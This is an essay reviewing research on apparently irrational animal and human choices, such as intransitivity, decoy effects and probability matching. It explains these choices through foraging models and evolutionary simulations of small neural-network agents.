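An animal that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A, its choices are intransitive, and no ranking of the three options can explain them. Experiments have found such choices in several species. Two models suggest that sound decision rules can produce them if the options available now are likely to be available again soon.

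In the first, an unchosen option serves as insurance. Fawcett and colleagues describe a feeding site with plenty of food and many predators. A well-fed animal avoids it but can go there in an emergency, so it can spend today at a safe site with little food. Without the dangerous site, it may have to take a moderate risk now to build up its reserves. Its choice between two sites depends on a third that it isn't using. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) showed that this kind of insurance can also produce intransitive choices.

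According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the second model requires only that current options indicate what will be available in the near future and that the options don't all take the same time to handle. It does not depend on the animal's reserves. An invented example shows how these two conditions can lead to a cycle.

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | Disappears after |
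|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 units | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| B | 10 units | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| C | 8 units | 4 minutes | 1 minute |

The animal meets food rarely, so it should get as much as it can each time. If it finds A and B, it should eat A first and then B, which will still be there two minutes later, for a total of 15 units. If it started with B, it would lose A. If it finds B and C, it has time for only one and should take B. If it finds A and C, it has time for only one and should take C. It therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

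In a laboratory test, the experimenter usually takes away whatever the animal does not choose. The larger meal is then always the better choice, and an animal that still starts with A when offered both A and B gets 5 units instead of 10.

### Starlings and useless information

Researchers mostly proposed these three explanations after the behaviour was known. But *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) used a foraging argument to predict when a known bias should disappear.

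Earlier experiments had found the bias in pigeons. In the starling version, a bird chose between two keys. One led to food 20% of the time, and as soon as the bird pecked it, the key changed to a colour that showed whether food was coming. The other led to food 50% of the time, but its colours gave no information about whether food was coming. With either key, the bird waited ten seconds for the outcome and could not change it.

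In the last three sessions of the first experiment, the six birds chose the informative key 99.9% of the time and got food on 20% of trials. The best choice would have brought food on 50%, so they gave up 60% of the food they could have had. Choosing at random would have brought food on 35% of trials, so their normalised score was (20 − 35) / (50 − 35) = −1, as far below random choice as a perfect score is above it. Their preference did not change when the experimenters cut the informative key's chance of food to 15% and then 10%. At 5%, the birds still chose it about three quarters of the time on average, though they varied a good deal. They stopped choosing it only when it never gave food.

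The birds had learned what the colours meant. When they could choose between the colours directly, they chose the one that signalled certain food over the uncertain ones in 83 to 89% of trials, and the one that signalled no food over the uncertain ones in only 4 to 6%.

Vasconcelos and colleagues compare the keys to two kinds of prey. A predator that sees that its prey is certain to escape can give up and look for another, so failed chases cost it almost no time. Let s be the time spent searching, t the length of a full chase and p the chance of a catch. If eating takes no time, the rates of return are:

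prey that gives no early sign: p / (s + t)

prey that shows at once whether it will escape: p / (s + p × t)

If the animal also ignores search time, the second expression becomes 1/t, whatever p is. That would explain why the starlings hardly reacted when the chance of food fell. But in the experiment, a bird that knew no food was coming still had to wait the full ten seconds.

The argument is weaker because it has to ignore search time. With catch rates of 20% and 50% and a ten-second chase, the informative prey is the better choice only if searching takes less than about 3.3 seconds. Trials in the experiment were 25 seconds apart, so the 50% key would have been almost twice as good even if the birds had been able to leave early. Vasconcelos and colleagues answer that animals learn the value of a signal relative to its background. If animals then divide their choices in proportion to value,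 as the matching law holds, any background that both options share does not affect the comparison. They add that wild animals mostly meet prey one at a time, so their choice mechanisms are not adapted to picking between two at once. The explanation therefore combines a rule that is useful in nature with a limitation that rarely matters there.

The second experiment tested the explanation with three groups of birds. A control group repeated the first experiment and chose the informative key 98% of the time. The second group never saw the colour that signalled food, which should have weakened the preference if the birds were drawn to a rare good signal. These birds at first preferred the 50% key but eventually chose the informative one just as often as the controls. For the third group, the ten-second wait came before the informative colour instead of after it. The colours and probabilities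 were the same, but the information now came too late to save any time, even in the wild. These birds almost never chose the informative key.

The third group shows that starlings can learn to pick the better option in this apparatus, so neither the equipment nor unfamiliar signals can explain the losses in the other groups. It also ties the bias to the time between the news and the outcome, the one feature that matters in the foraging argument. But the result would also fit a general liking for early news, which people show too, and the experiment can't show why that liking evolved.

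### Hunger as a hidden difference

Some apparent errors may have nothing to do with the decision rule. People can read about their options, but animals have to try them repeatedly, and in a foraging experiment this also feeds them. Animals that learn about different sets of options may therefore differ in hunger when the test begins. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) examined whether such differences could explain the decoy effect, in which adding a poor third option changes the preference between two better ones. Economists regard this effect as irrational because an option worse than both should not affect the choice between them.

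The starlings chose between a large meal after a long wait and a small meal after a short one. Both gave the same amount of food per second of waiting. The decoys, a large meal with an even longer wait and a very small meal with a short wait, each gave half as much. Since trials were a minute apart, meal size affected how much the birds ate overall more than waiting time did, and birds trained with the large-meal decoy ate more.

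When experimenters did not control the food intake of six birds, the large meal tended to be more popular if the decoy was very small (p = 0.06). Some comparisons between the two treatments violated the standard rules of consistent choice. For another six birds, extra food evened out the difference in intake, and the violations disappeared. In a separate experiment without decoys, extra food shifted preferences in the same way. This shift makes sense if each additional unit of food matters less to a well-fed bird, since a hungrier bird then loses more by taking the small meal.

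Groups of six are too small to rule out a modest effect of the decoys themselves. The experiment without decoys is stronger evidence, because it produced the shift by changing only intake. Schuck-Paim and colleagues also reconsider a study of grey jays, in which the birds' earlier options seemed to affect how much risk they would take for three raisins instead of one. Birds in one group had already collected about 62 raisins each. Those in the other group had collected about 25 each and took more risks. The original researchers interpreted this as a cognitive bias, but the second group may have needed the raisins more.

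### Ecological rationality and simple rules

Fawcett and colleagues use the term ecological rationality for the fit between a decision rule and the statistical structure of the environment where it evolved. By this standard, the forager that stays after finding food is rational even when it loses 0.05 in the experimenter's patch. The term is also central to work on heuristics by Gerd Gigerenzer and others, who further claim that simple rules often predict new cases better than complicated ones because they fit less of the noise in past cases.

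The reason is a trade-off between two kinds of error, bias and variance. Bias is how far a rule is off on average, and variance is how much its estimates change with the particular cases it has seen. A rule's expected squared error on new cases is its bias squared plus its variance, apart from noise that no rule can predict. Suppose the chance of food differs between patches, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A forager that estimates each patch's chance from four visits has an expected squared error of about 0.06, because so few visits give a noisy estimate. A forager that ignores its visits and assumes 0.5 everywhere has an error of 0.01. Estimating from visits becomes more accurate only after more than 24 visits to each patch.

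Much of Gigerenzer and Brighton's evidence is of this kind. It comes from cross-validation, in which researchers fit a rule to some cases in a data set and test its predictions on the others. The take-the-best heuristic compares two options on the most informative cue and uses the next cue only if the first doesn't separate them. In these tests, it has often outperformed multiple regression, which weighs all the cues together.

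But new cases from the same data set can reveal only overfitting to instances. If the average patch now yields 0.8, with the same spread as before, the forager that assumes 0.5 has an error of 0.10, while one that estimates from four visits has an error of about 0.04. The simple rule was robust to noise because it had a built-in assumption about its environment, and the same assumption makes it fail when the environment changes. Halpern and Seeman's simulations show this too. When they made the safe food poorer and let the animal choose 90% of the time, survival under the "always safe" rule fell from 91% to about 70%, so simplicity alone was not enough to cope with the new setting. The slightly more complicated two-state rule did better, at 74%, and the hunger rule did far worse than either, at about 5%.

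Vasconcelos and colleagues also criticise the heuristics programme for its view of optimisation. Gigerenzer and Reinhard Selten had written that a theory of limited rationality can dispense with optimisation, since real animals and people can't perform the calculations. Vasconcelos and colleagues agree that starlings can't, but argue that the calculations are still useful to biologists. Natural selection does the optimising over many generations, and calculating what an ideal forager would do helps researchers understand the result. Their own experiment supports them, since the prediction about the delayed colour came from such a calculation. A list of the heuristics starlings use would not have produced that prediction unless it also explained what each heuristic was for.

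### Could be adaptive, or evolved because it was?

Researchers build these models by starting with a bias that existing theory cannot explain, then adding features of real environments until the bias appears. Such a model shows that the bias could be adaptive in some environment, but not that the animal's ancestors lived in that environment or that the bias spread for that reason. Because the modellers already know which behaviour they want to explain and can choose what to add, reproducing it is weak evidence for either claim.

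The method can explain both optimism and pessimism. If animals rarely move between patches, selection favors pessimism, because a family that acts as if conditions will be good may die out in a bad year. If they move more and conditions last for generations, selection favors optimism, because a family in a good patch can multiply for a long time. Because the theory can explain either bias, it becomes testable only when someone measures how much a species moves and how long good conditions last.

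One of the two rival accounts that Fawcett and colleagues acknowledge is that animals make errors because of constraints in how their brains work. At certain doses, for example, the roundworm *C. elegans* prefers the smell of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces this cycle to interactions within single sensory neurons. *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* attributes inconsistent choices to the way the worm's smell pathways scale their signals. Neither explanation requires any assumption about future food supplies. But describing the wiring does not fully settle the matter, because selection may have shaped it. To decide between the accounts, one would need to know whether a worm without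 the inconsistency would do worse in nature.

The other rival explanation is that many errors do too little harm for selection to remove them. On this account, a bias has no benefit in any environment, whereas the main argument holds that it helps in nature. The forager in the patch example, for instance, gains 0.047 more per choice in the wild by following its rule than it would by always leaving. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys chose more consistently when hungry, and that a monkey that had eaten its fill sometimes chose foods in cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A). This fits the rival explanation, because a full monkey loses little by picking the wrong snack. However, a full monkey may also pay less attention, so the result doesn't establish why the inconsistency exists.

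More than one adaptive explanation is also possible. The simulations in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* suggest that departures from risk neutrality can become competitive as selection pressure rises. The cause would then be competition rather than the persistence of good and bad conditions.

Fawcett and colleagues respond to the charge of storytelling by arguing that a model should also predict where a bias will be strongest. Their theory implies that many biases should be stronger in species whose food supply fluctuates strongly. Animals that live on fruit or nectar, which come in clumps and soon disappear, should therefore show these biases more than grazers.

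Researchers have found contrast effects in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. Ecology might explain this difference, but so might ancestry, since related species share much of their nervous systems.

In *Context-dependent preferences in wild fruit bats*, Hemingway, Aversa and colleagues (2021) gave 18 Jamaican fruit bats a choice between ripe banana and papaya, with or without unripe banana as a decoy. Among choices of ripe banana or papaya, the share that went to ripe banana was 20 percentage points higher when the decoy was present (95% confidence interval 8 to 35). Eleven bats shifted towards ripe banana, four shifted away and three did not change. Earlier work had found no decoy effect in a close relative, the frog-eating bat, and Hemingway and colleagues suggest that diet may explain the difference.

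This is the direction the theory predicts, but a comparison of two species cannot separate the effect of diet from the effects of their other differences. The decoy may also have been relevant, because some of the bats ate more unripe banana than papaya. A stronger test would need to compare many species and measure how their food varies in time and space.

Experimental evolution would be a more direct test. Fawcett and colleagues suggest using fruit flies, nematodes or other organisms with short generations, and controlling how often conditions switch. This would provide the native agents that comparisons between wild species lack, and it would allow precise predictions. In the patch example, the chance of food after a reward is 0.32 + 0.36q, where q is the probability that the patch keeps its state. This chance exceeds 0.55 only if q is above about 0.64, so populations should evolve to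 stay after finding food when q is above that value and to leave when it is below.

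## Agents evolved on patterned sequences and tested on random ones

Feher da Silva and Baldo used a computer simulation to examine whether evolution in a world of regular patterns could produce a mistake that people make in a guessing task. In the task, a light flashes on the left or right of a screen, and the person guesses the side before each flash. If two thirds of the flashes come on the left, in random order, the best strategy is to guess left every time, which is called perseveration or maximising. Most adults instead guess left about two thirds of the time, which is called probability matching. A simulation lets researchers control exactly what every generation experiences, which is impossible with wild animals.

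### Learning to repeat a string

Each agent was a small neural network that had to predict a sequence of 2,916 binary digits, one at a time. Its fitness was the number of correct predictions. The sequence was one string repeated throughout, so the string 101 gave 101101101 and so on. Strings were 3, 9, 27, 81, 243 or 729 digits long, and two thirds of the digits in each string were 1s. The shortest strings repeated 972 times in an agent's life and the longest four times.

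The networks had one input, four or eight hidden neurons, and one output. The input was +5 if the agent's last prediction was right and −5 if it was wrong. An agent that predicts perfectly therefore gets the same input at every step, even though its output has to keep changing. The networks could do this because their connections strengthened or weakened during the agent's lifetime, depending on whether the neurons at both ends fired together (Hebbian learning).

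In each simulation, 100 agents in five groups of 20 evolved for 1,000 generations. To choose a parent, the program drew two agents at random from a group and took the one with the higher score. Each child took every gene from one of two parents, with a 5% chance of a small mutation. Every 100 generations, the best agent in each group migrated to a randomly chosen group.

Feher da Silva and Baldo ran 12 simulations for each combination of string length and network size, 144 in all. They then tested the last generation on a shuffled sequence with the same proportions of 0s and 1s.

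When the string was short and the network large, the agents learned the string and predicted almost every digit correctly. Their accuracy fell to about 56% on the shuffled sequence. When the string was too long for the network, the agents evolved to predict 1 nearly every time, and they were right about 67% of the time on both their own sequence and the shuffled one.

### Where the 44 points went

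These percentages follow from a short calculation. Let p be the share of 1s in a random sequence and r the share of 1s among an agent's predictions. Since the predictions can't be related to what comes next,

accuracy = r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)

With p = 2/3, this simplifies to (1 + r) / 3. An agent that perseverates has r = 1 and is right 2/3 of the time. An agent that matches has r = 2/3 and is right 5/9 of the time, or about 56%. An agent that guesses at random is right 1/2 of the time.

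The agents that had learned their string therefore lost about 44 percentage points, but 33 of these were unavoidable, because no rule can be right more than 67% of the time on such a sequence. The other 11 points were due to the agents' rule. The table gives normalised scores in brackets.

| | Patterned sequence | Shuffled sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that learned the string | 100% (1.00) | 56% (0.33) |
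| Agents that perseverated | 67% (0.33) | 67% (1.00) |

The perseverating agents evolved on long strings rather than shuffled sequences, so they were not native agents. But they did as well as any agent could on the shuffled sequence, so a native agent would not have beaten them. The pattern-learning agents therefore also scored 11 points lower than a native agent would have. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap this large, because over 2,916 predictions it shifts a matching agent's accuracy by only about one point.

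The formula does not account for how an agent arrives at its predictions. An agent that repeated 101 forever, regardless of its results, would also score 56% on a shuffled sequence, and so would one that predicted at random, choosing 1 two-thirds of the time. Probability matching describes only how often an agent gives each answer, so the score alone does not show that the agents were searching for a pattern.

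In one published example, an agent that had evolved on a three-digit string was tested on 26 digits of a shuffled sequence. It predicted 1 on 20 of them and was right 14 times, whereas predicting 1 every time would have given 18 correct answers. Its 0s came at irregular intervals, so it was not simply repeating its string. Its errors had evidently disrupted the pattern of its predictions.

An agent that has mastered its string hardly ever receives the −5 signal, but on the shuffled sequence it receives it on about 44% of steps. Selection had little opportunity to shape how the successful networks responded to so many errors. The 11-point loss could therefore come from agents continuing to predict a pattern, or just from networks responding erratically to a signal they rarely received in training. Researchers could test this by giving agents a perfectly regular sequence but reversing the feedback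 on some steps. If the agents' predictions became just as irregular, the −5 signals alone would be enough to explain the change.

### When learning patterns still pays

Learning patterns gains an agent 1/3 over perseveration when there is a pattern and costs it 1/9 when there is none. Suppose a share q of the sequences that an agent meets have patterns it can learn. It does better on average than a perseverating agent if

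q × 1/3 > (1 − q) × 1/9

which simplifies to q > 1/4. Pattern learning therefore pays if more than a quarter of sequences have patterns, even though it lowers the agent's score on all the others.

The threshold depends on how common the more frequent digit is. For any p between 1/2 and 1, the gain is 1 − p and the loss is (2p − 1)(1 − p), so the condition becomes

q > (2p − 1) / 2p

At p = 0.75, where the loss from matching is largest, a third of sequences must have patterns for the gain from finding them to offset that loss. At p = 0.9, the share is 44%. It never reaches half because, as Feher da Silva and Baldo note, the gain from finding a pattern exceeds the loss from matching at every frequency below 1.

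This calculation assumes that the agent always finds the pattern in a patterned sequence. If it finds only half of the patterns and matches on all other sequences, more than half of all sequences must have patterns for it to score higher than the other agent at p = 2/3. The calculation also compares only two kinds of agent. A third kind, which looked for a pattern and switched to perseveration when it found none, could outperform both.

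Feher da Silva and Baldo accept that such an agent is possible but doubt that it would evolve where every sequence has a learnable pattern. Their doubt is reasonable, since that environment doesn't reward recognising randomness. They also ask how an agent would know when to stop looking for a pattern. This is easy to decide for a three-digit string, because the chance that 30 random digits would repeat one of the three possible strings is less than one in ten million. With a 729-digit string, the agent would live a quarter of its life before the first repetition began, and would have to remember all 729 digits to notice it.

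Evolving agents on a mix of patterned and shuffled sequences would show whether selection can produce the switch. If agents learned to perseverate on the shuffled sequences without losing accuracy on the patterned ones, the 11-point loss would be due to the lack of shuffled sequences in the original training environment. If they could not, small networks may only be able to improve at one task by getting worse at the other.

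### One string per agent

The simulations do not show whether the agents had learned to find patterns in general. Every agent in a simulation and all its ancestors met the same string. Over 1,000 generations, selection could encode that string in the genes, so that agents had nothing to discover during life. Feher da Silva and Baldo acknowledge that each agent is an expert in one pattern and cannot generalise to others, or to sequences with different proportions of 0s and 1s.

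The agents had therefore overfitted to instances. If their intended task was to predict binary sequences of any kind, they had also overfitted to a setting, because their success depended on the sequence repeating. The shuffled test both replaces the familiar string and removes all repetition, so it cannot separate the two kinds of overfitting. A test on new repeating strings would, but the study did not include one.

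Such a test would need little extra work. The three possible strings of length 3 (011, 101 and 110) produce the same cycle from different starting points, so an agent that evolved on 101 could start one digit later, on 011. If it used its errors to find its place in the cycle, its accuracy would soon return to near 100%. If it recited 101 regardless, it would get only one digit in three right, far worse than on a random sequence, even though 011 is just as regular as 101. There are 84 possible strings of length 9 with six 1s, enough to evolve agents on some and test them on others.

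Feher da Silva and Baldo try to get round the limitation with a thought experiment. They imagine combining 12 agents, each an expert in a different string, into one individual whose networks compete to give the answer. They expect this individual to do badly on a random sequence because none of its 12 patterns would fit, and they expect the same of an individual that had learned many more. If they are right, varied training on patterns would reduce overfitting to instances (particular patterns) but not to the setting (patterned sequences). But they did not simulate the combined individual, and its behaviour would depend on how the networks competed. For instance, a majority vote among 12 different patterns would often produce 1, since 1 is the more common digit in all of them, and could come close to perseveration.

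### Matching as insurance against shared risk

Probability matching could also have evolved for a reason unrelated to patterns. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, Brennan and Lo (2012) consider animals that choose once in their lives where to nest. Each generation is sunny with probability 0.75 and rainy with probability 0.25. In a sunny generation, a nest in the valley produces three offspring and a nest on the plateau produces none, and in a rainy generation these numbers are reversed. Offspring inherit their parent's probability f of nesting in the valley.

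An individual that always picks the valley has the most offspring on average, 2.25 against 1.875 for one that picks it 75% of the time. But the weather is the same for everyone. In a sunny generation, a large population with probability f multiplies by 3f, and in a rainy one by 3(1 − f). Over four typical generations, three sunny and one rainy, it grows by a factor of

(3f)³ × 3(1 − f)

This is largest when f = 0.75, where it is about 8.5. At f = 0.9 it is 5.9, and at f = 1 it is zero, because the first rainy generation kills all the offspring. In Brennan and Lo's simulation, each type began with ten individuals. The type that always chose the valley grew to almost 16 million by generation 13, then died out in generation 14. The matching type had about 31,000 individuals by generation 13 and 174 million by generation 25.

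The result depends on the nests sharing the same risk. If each nest's weather were independent, good and bad luck would average out within every generation, and the type that always chose the valley would win. The result also depends on how bad the wrong choice is. If a wrong choice still produced some offspring, a population could survive it, and if it produced enough, randomising would no longer be worthwhile.

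This mechanism cannot explain the agents that Feher da Silva and Baldo evolved. All the agents in a simulation met the same sequence in every generation, and each agent's fitness was summed over thousands of predictions, so there were no bad generations to hedge against. Shared risk would raise the one-quarter threshold, though, if a whole generation met either patterned or random sequences and the number of offspring was proportional to accuracy. Growth would then compound across generations, and selection would favor pattern learning only if (5/9)^(1 − q) > 2/3, where q is the fraction of generations with patterns. This requires patterns in more than about 31% of generations.

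The two explanations also differ on what is wrong with the laboratory task. In one, the experimenter has removed the patterns, and in the other, the experimenter has replaced a shared risk with one that each person faces separately. In both explanations, matching is a rule that suits another environment, but they predict that it will disappear under different conditions.

### Evidence from people and baboons

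Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, tested the insurance explanation by changing the payoffs. Participants guessed which of two film stars would appear on a screen. One star appeared 70% of the time. A correct guess earned two virtual dollars, while a wrong guess earned some participants nothing and others one dollar. If the payoffs were offspring and the risk were shared, evolution would favour matching when a wrong guess earned nothing, and always choosing the more common star when it earned one dollar.

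Among the 75 participants with usable data, those in the first group did randomise more (p = 0.022), although neither group behaved exactly as the model predicts. The first group earned twice as much for choosing correctly, and larger rewards usually improve performance in such tasks, so an ordinary incentive effect would have made that group randomise less. But 44% of participants reported finding a pattern in the random sequence, and they randomised more than the rest. In a statistical model of people's choices, this difference was somewhat larger than the one between the payoff groups. The experiment therefore offers some support for both explanations.

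An earlier human study weakens the case for a link between searching for patterns and matching. In *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017) had 84 people make 300 guesses in a task where one side was correct 70% of the time. Participants chose that side 77% of the time in the last 100 trials. The researchers fitted a model in which a person learns what usually follows the last few outcomes, and estimated that about 85% of participants were searching for patterns, nearly all of them using one or two previous outcomes.

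They then simulated people with the fitted settings, who chose the more common side 76% of the time. This figure rose to 82% when the simulated people did not search for patterns, to 89% when they did not give extra weight to recent outcomes, and to 94% when they did not explore (try the option that had so far been less rewarding). Pattern search by itself accounted for only a small part of the loss. Feher da Silva and colleagues suggest that all three habits come from uncertainty about how the outcomes arise, so a belief in hidden patterns may also lower performance by encouraging exploration.

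Their simulations also show that an agent can search for patterns and still end up perseverating, or making the same choice every time. If left is correct 70% of the time in random order, left is the more common outcome after every possible history. An agent that records what follows each history, and forgets nothing, will eventually choose left whatever came before. Learning patterns therefore doesn't have to cause a loss like the 11 points in the 2012 simulation, which came from the particular way those small networks produced their strings.

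Sources disagree about which species match. Feher da Silva and Baldo listed fish and pigeons with rats and monkeys among the animals that tend to perseverate. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, agree about rats and monkeys but report that fish, pigeons and cockroaches match. If matching were a by-product of a large capacity for learning patterns, we would not expect cockroaches to do it.

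Saldana and colleagues gave closely matched tasks to people and to Guinea baboons. The baboons maximised with both two and three options, as long as wrong answers went unrewarded. People matched or nearly matched with two options, but chose the best option more often with three. The proposed explanation is that a third option makes patterns harder to look for, so people give up the search. The insurance model does not obviously predict this, nor does it explain why children and other primates maximise more than adult humans. But some adults match even when they see only the totals and have no sequence to search, so pattern search cannot explain every case. Matching probably has several causes, which limits how much the simulation can reveal about why people do it. The simulation is still good evidence that selection on patterns can produce agents that do worse on random sequences than agents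 that never learned a pattern.

### Agents evolved with clear and noisy evidence

Shuffling removes a regularity that the agents depended on, but a task can also become simpler because the evidence is less noisy. Kvam and colleagues varied the noise in a task where agents had to identify a source from pairs of digits. Their simulations covered seven levels of reliability, from 60% to 90%, and nine waiting periods, from 10 to 50 pairs, during which an agent could not answer. They evolved 100 separate populations for each of the 63 combinations. Each agent's brain had 16 nodes, with two for receiving the digits, two for giving the answer, and 12 for memory and processing.

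The populations began with about 25 to 30 connections per brain, and all of them lost some in the first few hundred generations. After that, brains continued to shrink in the easiest environments, stayed about the same size in the intermediate ones, and grew in the hardest, where they still seemed to be growing at the end.

Since large brains carried no penalty, something else must have kept the others small. Kvam and colleagues suggest that a brain with more working parts offers more places for a mutation to do harm. They also suggest that easy tasks need fewer connections, so agents that lose some can survive.

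Most populations reached almost perfect accuracy. The main exceptions were populations that had noisy evidence and a short wait, and agents in one such condition were right only 82% of the time. A longer wait seems to have made complex strategies easier to evolve, probably because agents received more evidence before they could answer.

The study analysed agents only in the environments where they had evolved, so it shows that different environments produce different strategies but not how any strategy would perform elsewhere. Later work continues the approach. *Rewards, risks, and reaching the right strategy* (Kvam and Hintze, 2018), listed on the Cognition & Decision Modeling Laboratory's *Decision Brain* website, concerns evolutionary paths from heuristics to optimal decisions. *Computational evolution and ecologically rational decision making* (Kvam, Hintze and colleagues, 2019) discusses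 how evolutionary models can help explain how organisms deal with uncertainty. Neither the first work's title nor the second's online companion mentions moving agents between environments, so neither indicates whether the strategies would transfer.

A calculation suggests that an agent evolved in the hardest environment would do better in a simpler one. If the agent counted the unmixed pairs for each source and answered when one source led by four, it would be correct about 96% of the time at 60% reliability, where an unmixed pair is 2.25 times as likely to be right as wrong. It would need about 18 pairs on average. At 90% reliability, it would almost never be wrong and would need only about five pairs. By contrast, an agent from the easy environment that answers on the first unmixed pair would fall from 99% accuracy to 69% in the hardest environment. Reducing noise keeps the evidence connected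 to the answer, unlike shuffling the strings, which destroyed the connection between past and future digits.

The evolved brains may not count so precisely. For example, a brain with 12 working nodes that evolved on noisy evidence might mishandle a long run of pairs that all favour one source, because such runs were rare in training.

Shortening the waiting period could expose a different weakness. In an environment with a wait of 50 pairs, an agent's output before the 50th pair does not affect its score, so selection does not act against early signals. If the experimenter cut the wait to ten pairs, a premature signal would count as the agent's answer. The agent could then fail even though the evidence was just as clear and the rules were less restrictive. Testing the existing agents under all 63 conditions would check both predictions without evolving new agents, and the agents that evolved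 in each condition could serve as its native agents.

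## Foragers evolved in groups and tested alone

Many animals feed among competitors, but laboratory tests of choice often use one animal at a time. An animal that has to share food can do well by dividing its visits between a rich source and a poor one, but an animal feeding alone may do better by staying at the rich source. Anil Seth used evolved agents to investigate whether this difference could explain the matching law, a well-known regularity in animal choice.

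### The matching law

According to the matching law, animals divide their choices among options in proportion to the rewards they get from each. For two options, A and B,

n_A / (n_A + n_B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

where n is the number of times the animal chose an option and s is the number of those choices that brought a reward. If 30 of 60 visits to A bring food and 20 of 40 visits to B do, both sides equal 0.6. As *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* (2025) points out, this is equivalent to having the same success rate at every option, here 50%. Researchers first observed the pattern in pigeons and later in flies, mice, rats, monkeys and people.

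*The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024) gives a more flexible version:

log(B₁/B₂) = a × log(R₁/R₂) + log b

Here B₁ and B₂ are how often the animal chooses each of two options, R₁ and R₂ are how often each option brings a reward, b is any bias towards one option, and a is the animal's sensitivity to the difference in rewards. The original law is the case where a and b are both 1. If a is 0.5 and there is no bias, an animal that gets four times as many rewards from one option chooses it only twice as often as the other.

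Brennan and Lo treat the matching law as another name for probability matching, but the two can differ. Suppose option A gives a reward on 70% of visits and option B on 30%, whatever the forager did before. A probability matcher visits A 70% of the time, which violates the matching law because its success rates at the two options are unequal. A forager can satisfy the law here only by always choosing the same option, and if that option is A, the forager also maximises its reward. Herrnstein says in *Rational Choice Theory* (1990) that matching departs from reward maximisation in some environments but not in all.

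### The ideal free distribution

The corresponding idea for groups is the ideal free distribution, in which foragers spread out until none can gain by moving. Seth writes the intake of each forager in patch i as

W_i = Q × F_i × F* / N_i^m

where F* is the total amount of food, F_i is the patch's share of it, N_i is the number of foragers there and Q is their efficiency. The exponent m measures interference, or how much foragers reduce one another's intake, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (they split a fixed supply). Setting the intakes in the two patches equal gives

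log(N_A/N_B) = (1/m) × log(F_A/F_B)

Suppose patch A supplies 20 units of food a minute, patch B supplies 10, and there are 30 foragers. With m = 1, 20 of them should feed at A and 10 at B, so that each gets one unit a minute. A forager that moved from B to A would get 20/21, or about 0.95 units a minute. With m = 0.3, crowding reduces each forager's intake less, and about 27 of the 30 should feed at A.

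A forager tested alone, without the other 29, gets 20 units a minute at A and 10 at B. If it still spends two thirds of its time at A and one third at B, it averages 16.7, 17% less than it would get by staying at A. Choosing at random would average 15, so its normalised score is 0.33.

In the group example, though, no individual has to divide its time, because twenty foragers could always feed at A and ten always at B. Once the group has spread out, an individual gets roughly the same amount of food wherever it goes, so dividing its time barely reduces its intake but doesn't increase it either. Dividing time matters more when the foragers are identical and can't specialise. If all 30 always went to A, each would get 0.67 units a minute and the food at B would go to waste.

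Evolution can produce this kind of spread without anyone programming it. Griffith and Yaeger, in *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures*, placed up to 300 agents with simulated vision in a world with a band of food at each end. When the bands were the same size and new food had a 70% chance of landing in the richer one, 70% of the agents in the bands ended up there. For chances of 60%, 80% and 90%, the figures were 65%, 76% and 90%.

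The agents' spread across the bands depended on crowding reducing the food in the richer one. When the program always replaced food in the band where an agent had eaten it, nearly all the agents gathered in the richer band. Crowding no longer reduced the food there, so they had little reason to leave.

### Seth's evolved foragers

*Evolving behavioral choice* (Seth, 1999) treats choice as a product of the agent, its environment and the observer. In a 2007 model, Seth showed that an agent can appear to an observer to choose without having any component for comparing options. The agent had two wheels, two batteries, and sensors for two kinds of food and for deadly traps. Each wheel received signals through nine links, all active at once, and evolution shaped how each link converted a sensor reading into wheel speed. Selection favoured full batteries, and fit agents appeared within about 200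 generations. Seth concludes that successful choices can arise from loosely connected processes running in parallel. A change in such an agent's surroundings can change which food it reaches first, even if nothing inside the agent has changed.

The experiment on matching used a simpler world, with four grey and four black food items scattered over a square patch. Black food always refilled an agent's single battery. Grey food refilled it with probability P, which was 1, 0.66, 0.33 or 0, depending on the condition. An eaten item immediately reappeared somewhere else in the patch. The battery lost one unit per time step, and the agent died if the battery ran out. Fitness was the battery level summed over a life of at most 800 steps.

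For each value of P, Seth evolved some agents alone and others in groups of three genetically identical agents. Each run lasted 1,000 generations, and he repeated the whole set 12 times. He then took the fittest genotype from each condition and tested an agent carrying it alone with one grey and one black item. The agent started at equal distances from the two items, and the trial ended when it reached either. Each agent had 1,000 trials.

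The genes set the probability that a given sensor would detect a given kind of food when an item appeared, which could produce mixed choices. Suppose an agent heads for black food whenever it detects some, and for grey food otherwise. If it detects 75% of black items, it will choose black on 75% of trials without having learned this proportion from its successes and failures.

In the test, the best choice is black every time unless P is 1. An agent that instead divided its choices in proportion to the value of the two foods would choose black with probability 1/(1 + P). Its chance of a refill would be

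(1 + P²) / (1 + P)

With P = 0.33, the dividing agent would choose black on 75% of trials and get a refill on 83%. With P = 0.66, the figures would be 60% and 86%. An agent that always chose black would get a refill every time. The dividing agent's normalised score is (1 − P)/(1 + P), or about 0.50 when P = 0.33 and 0.20 when P = 0.66. The score is lower at the higher P, even though the agent gets more refills, because random choice also does well when both foods are good.

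Seth argues that living in groups can lead to choices of this kind. *On the relations between behaviour, mechanism, and environment* (Seth, 2000) describes behaviour that may be irrational in an isolated individual but rational in a group. *Modeling group foraging* (Seth, 2001) reports that a series of models with evolved foragers supports this hypothesis, and the 2007 article explains the matching law as an adaptation to competitive foraging.

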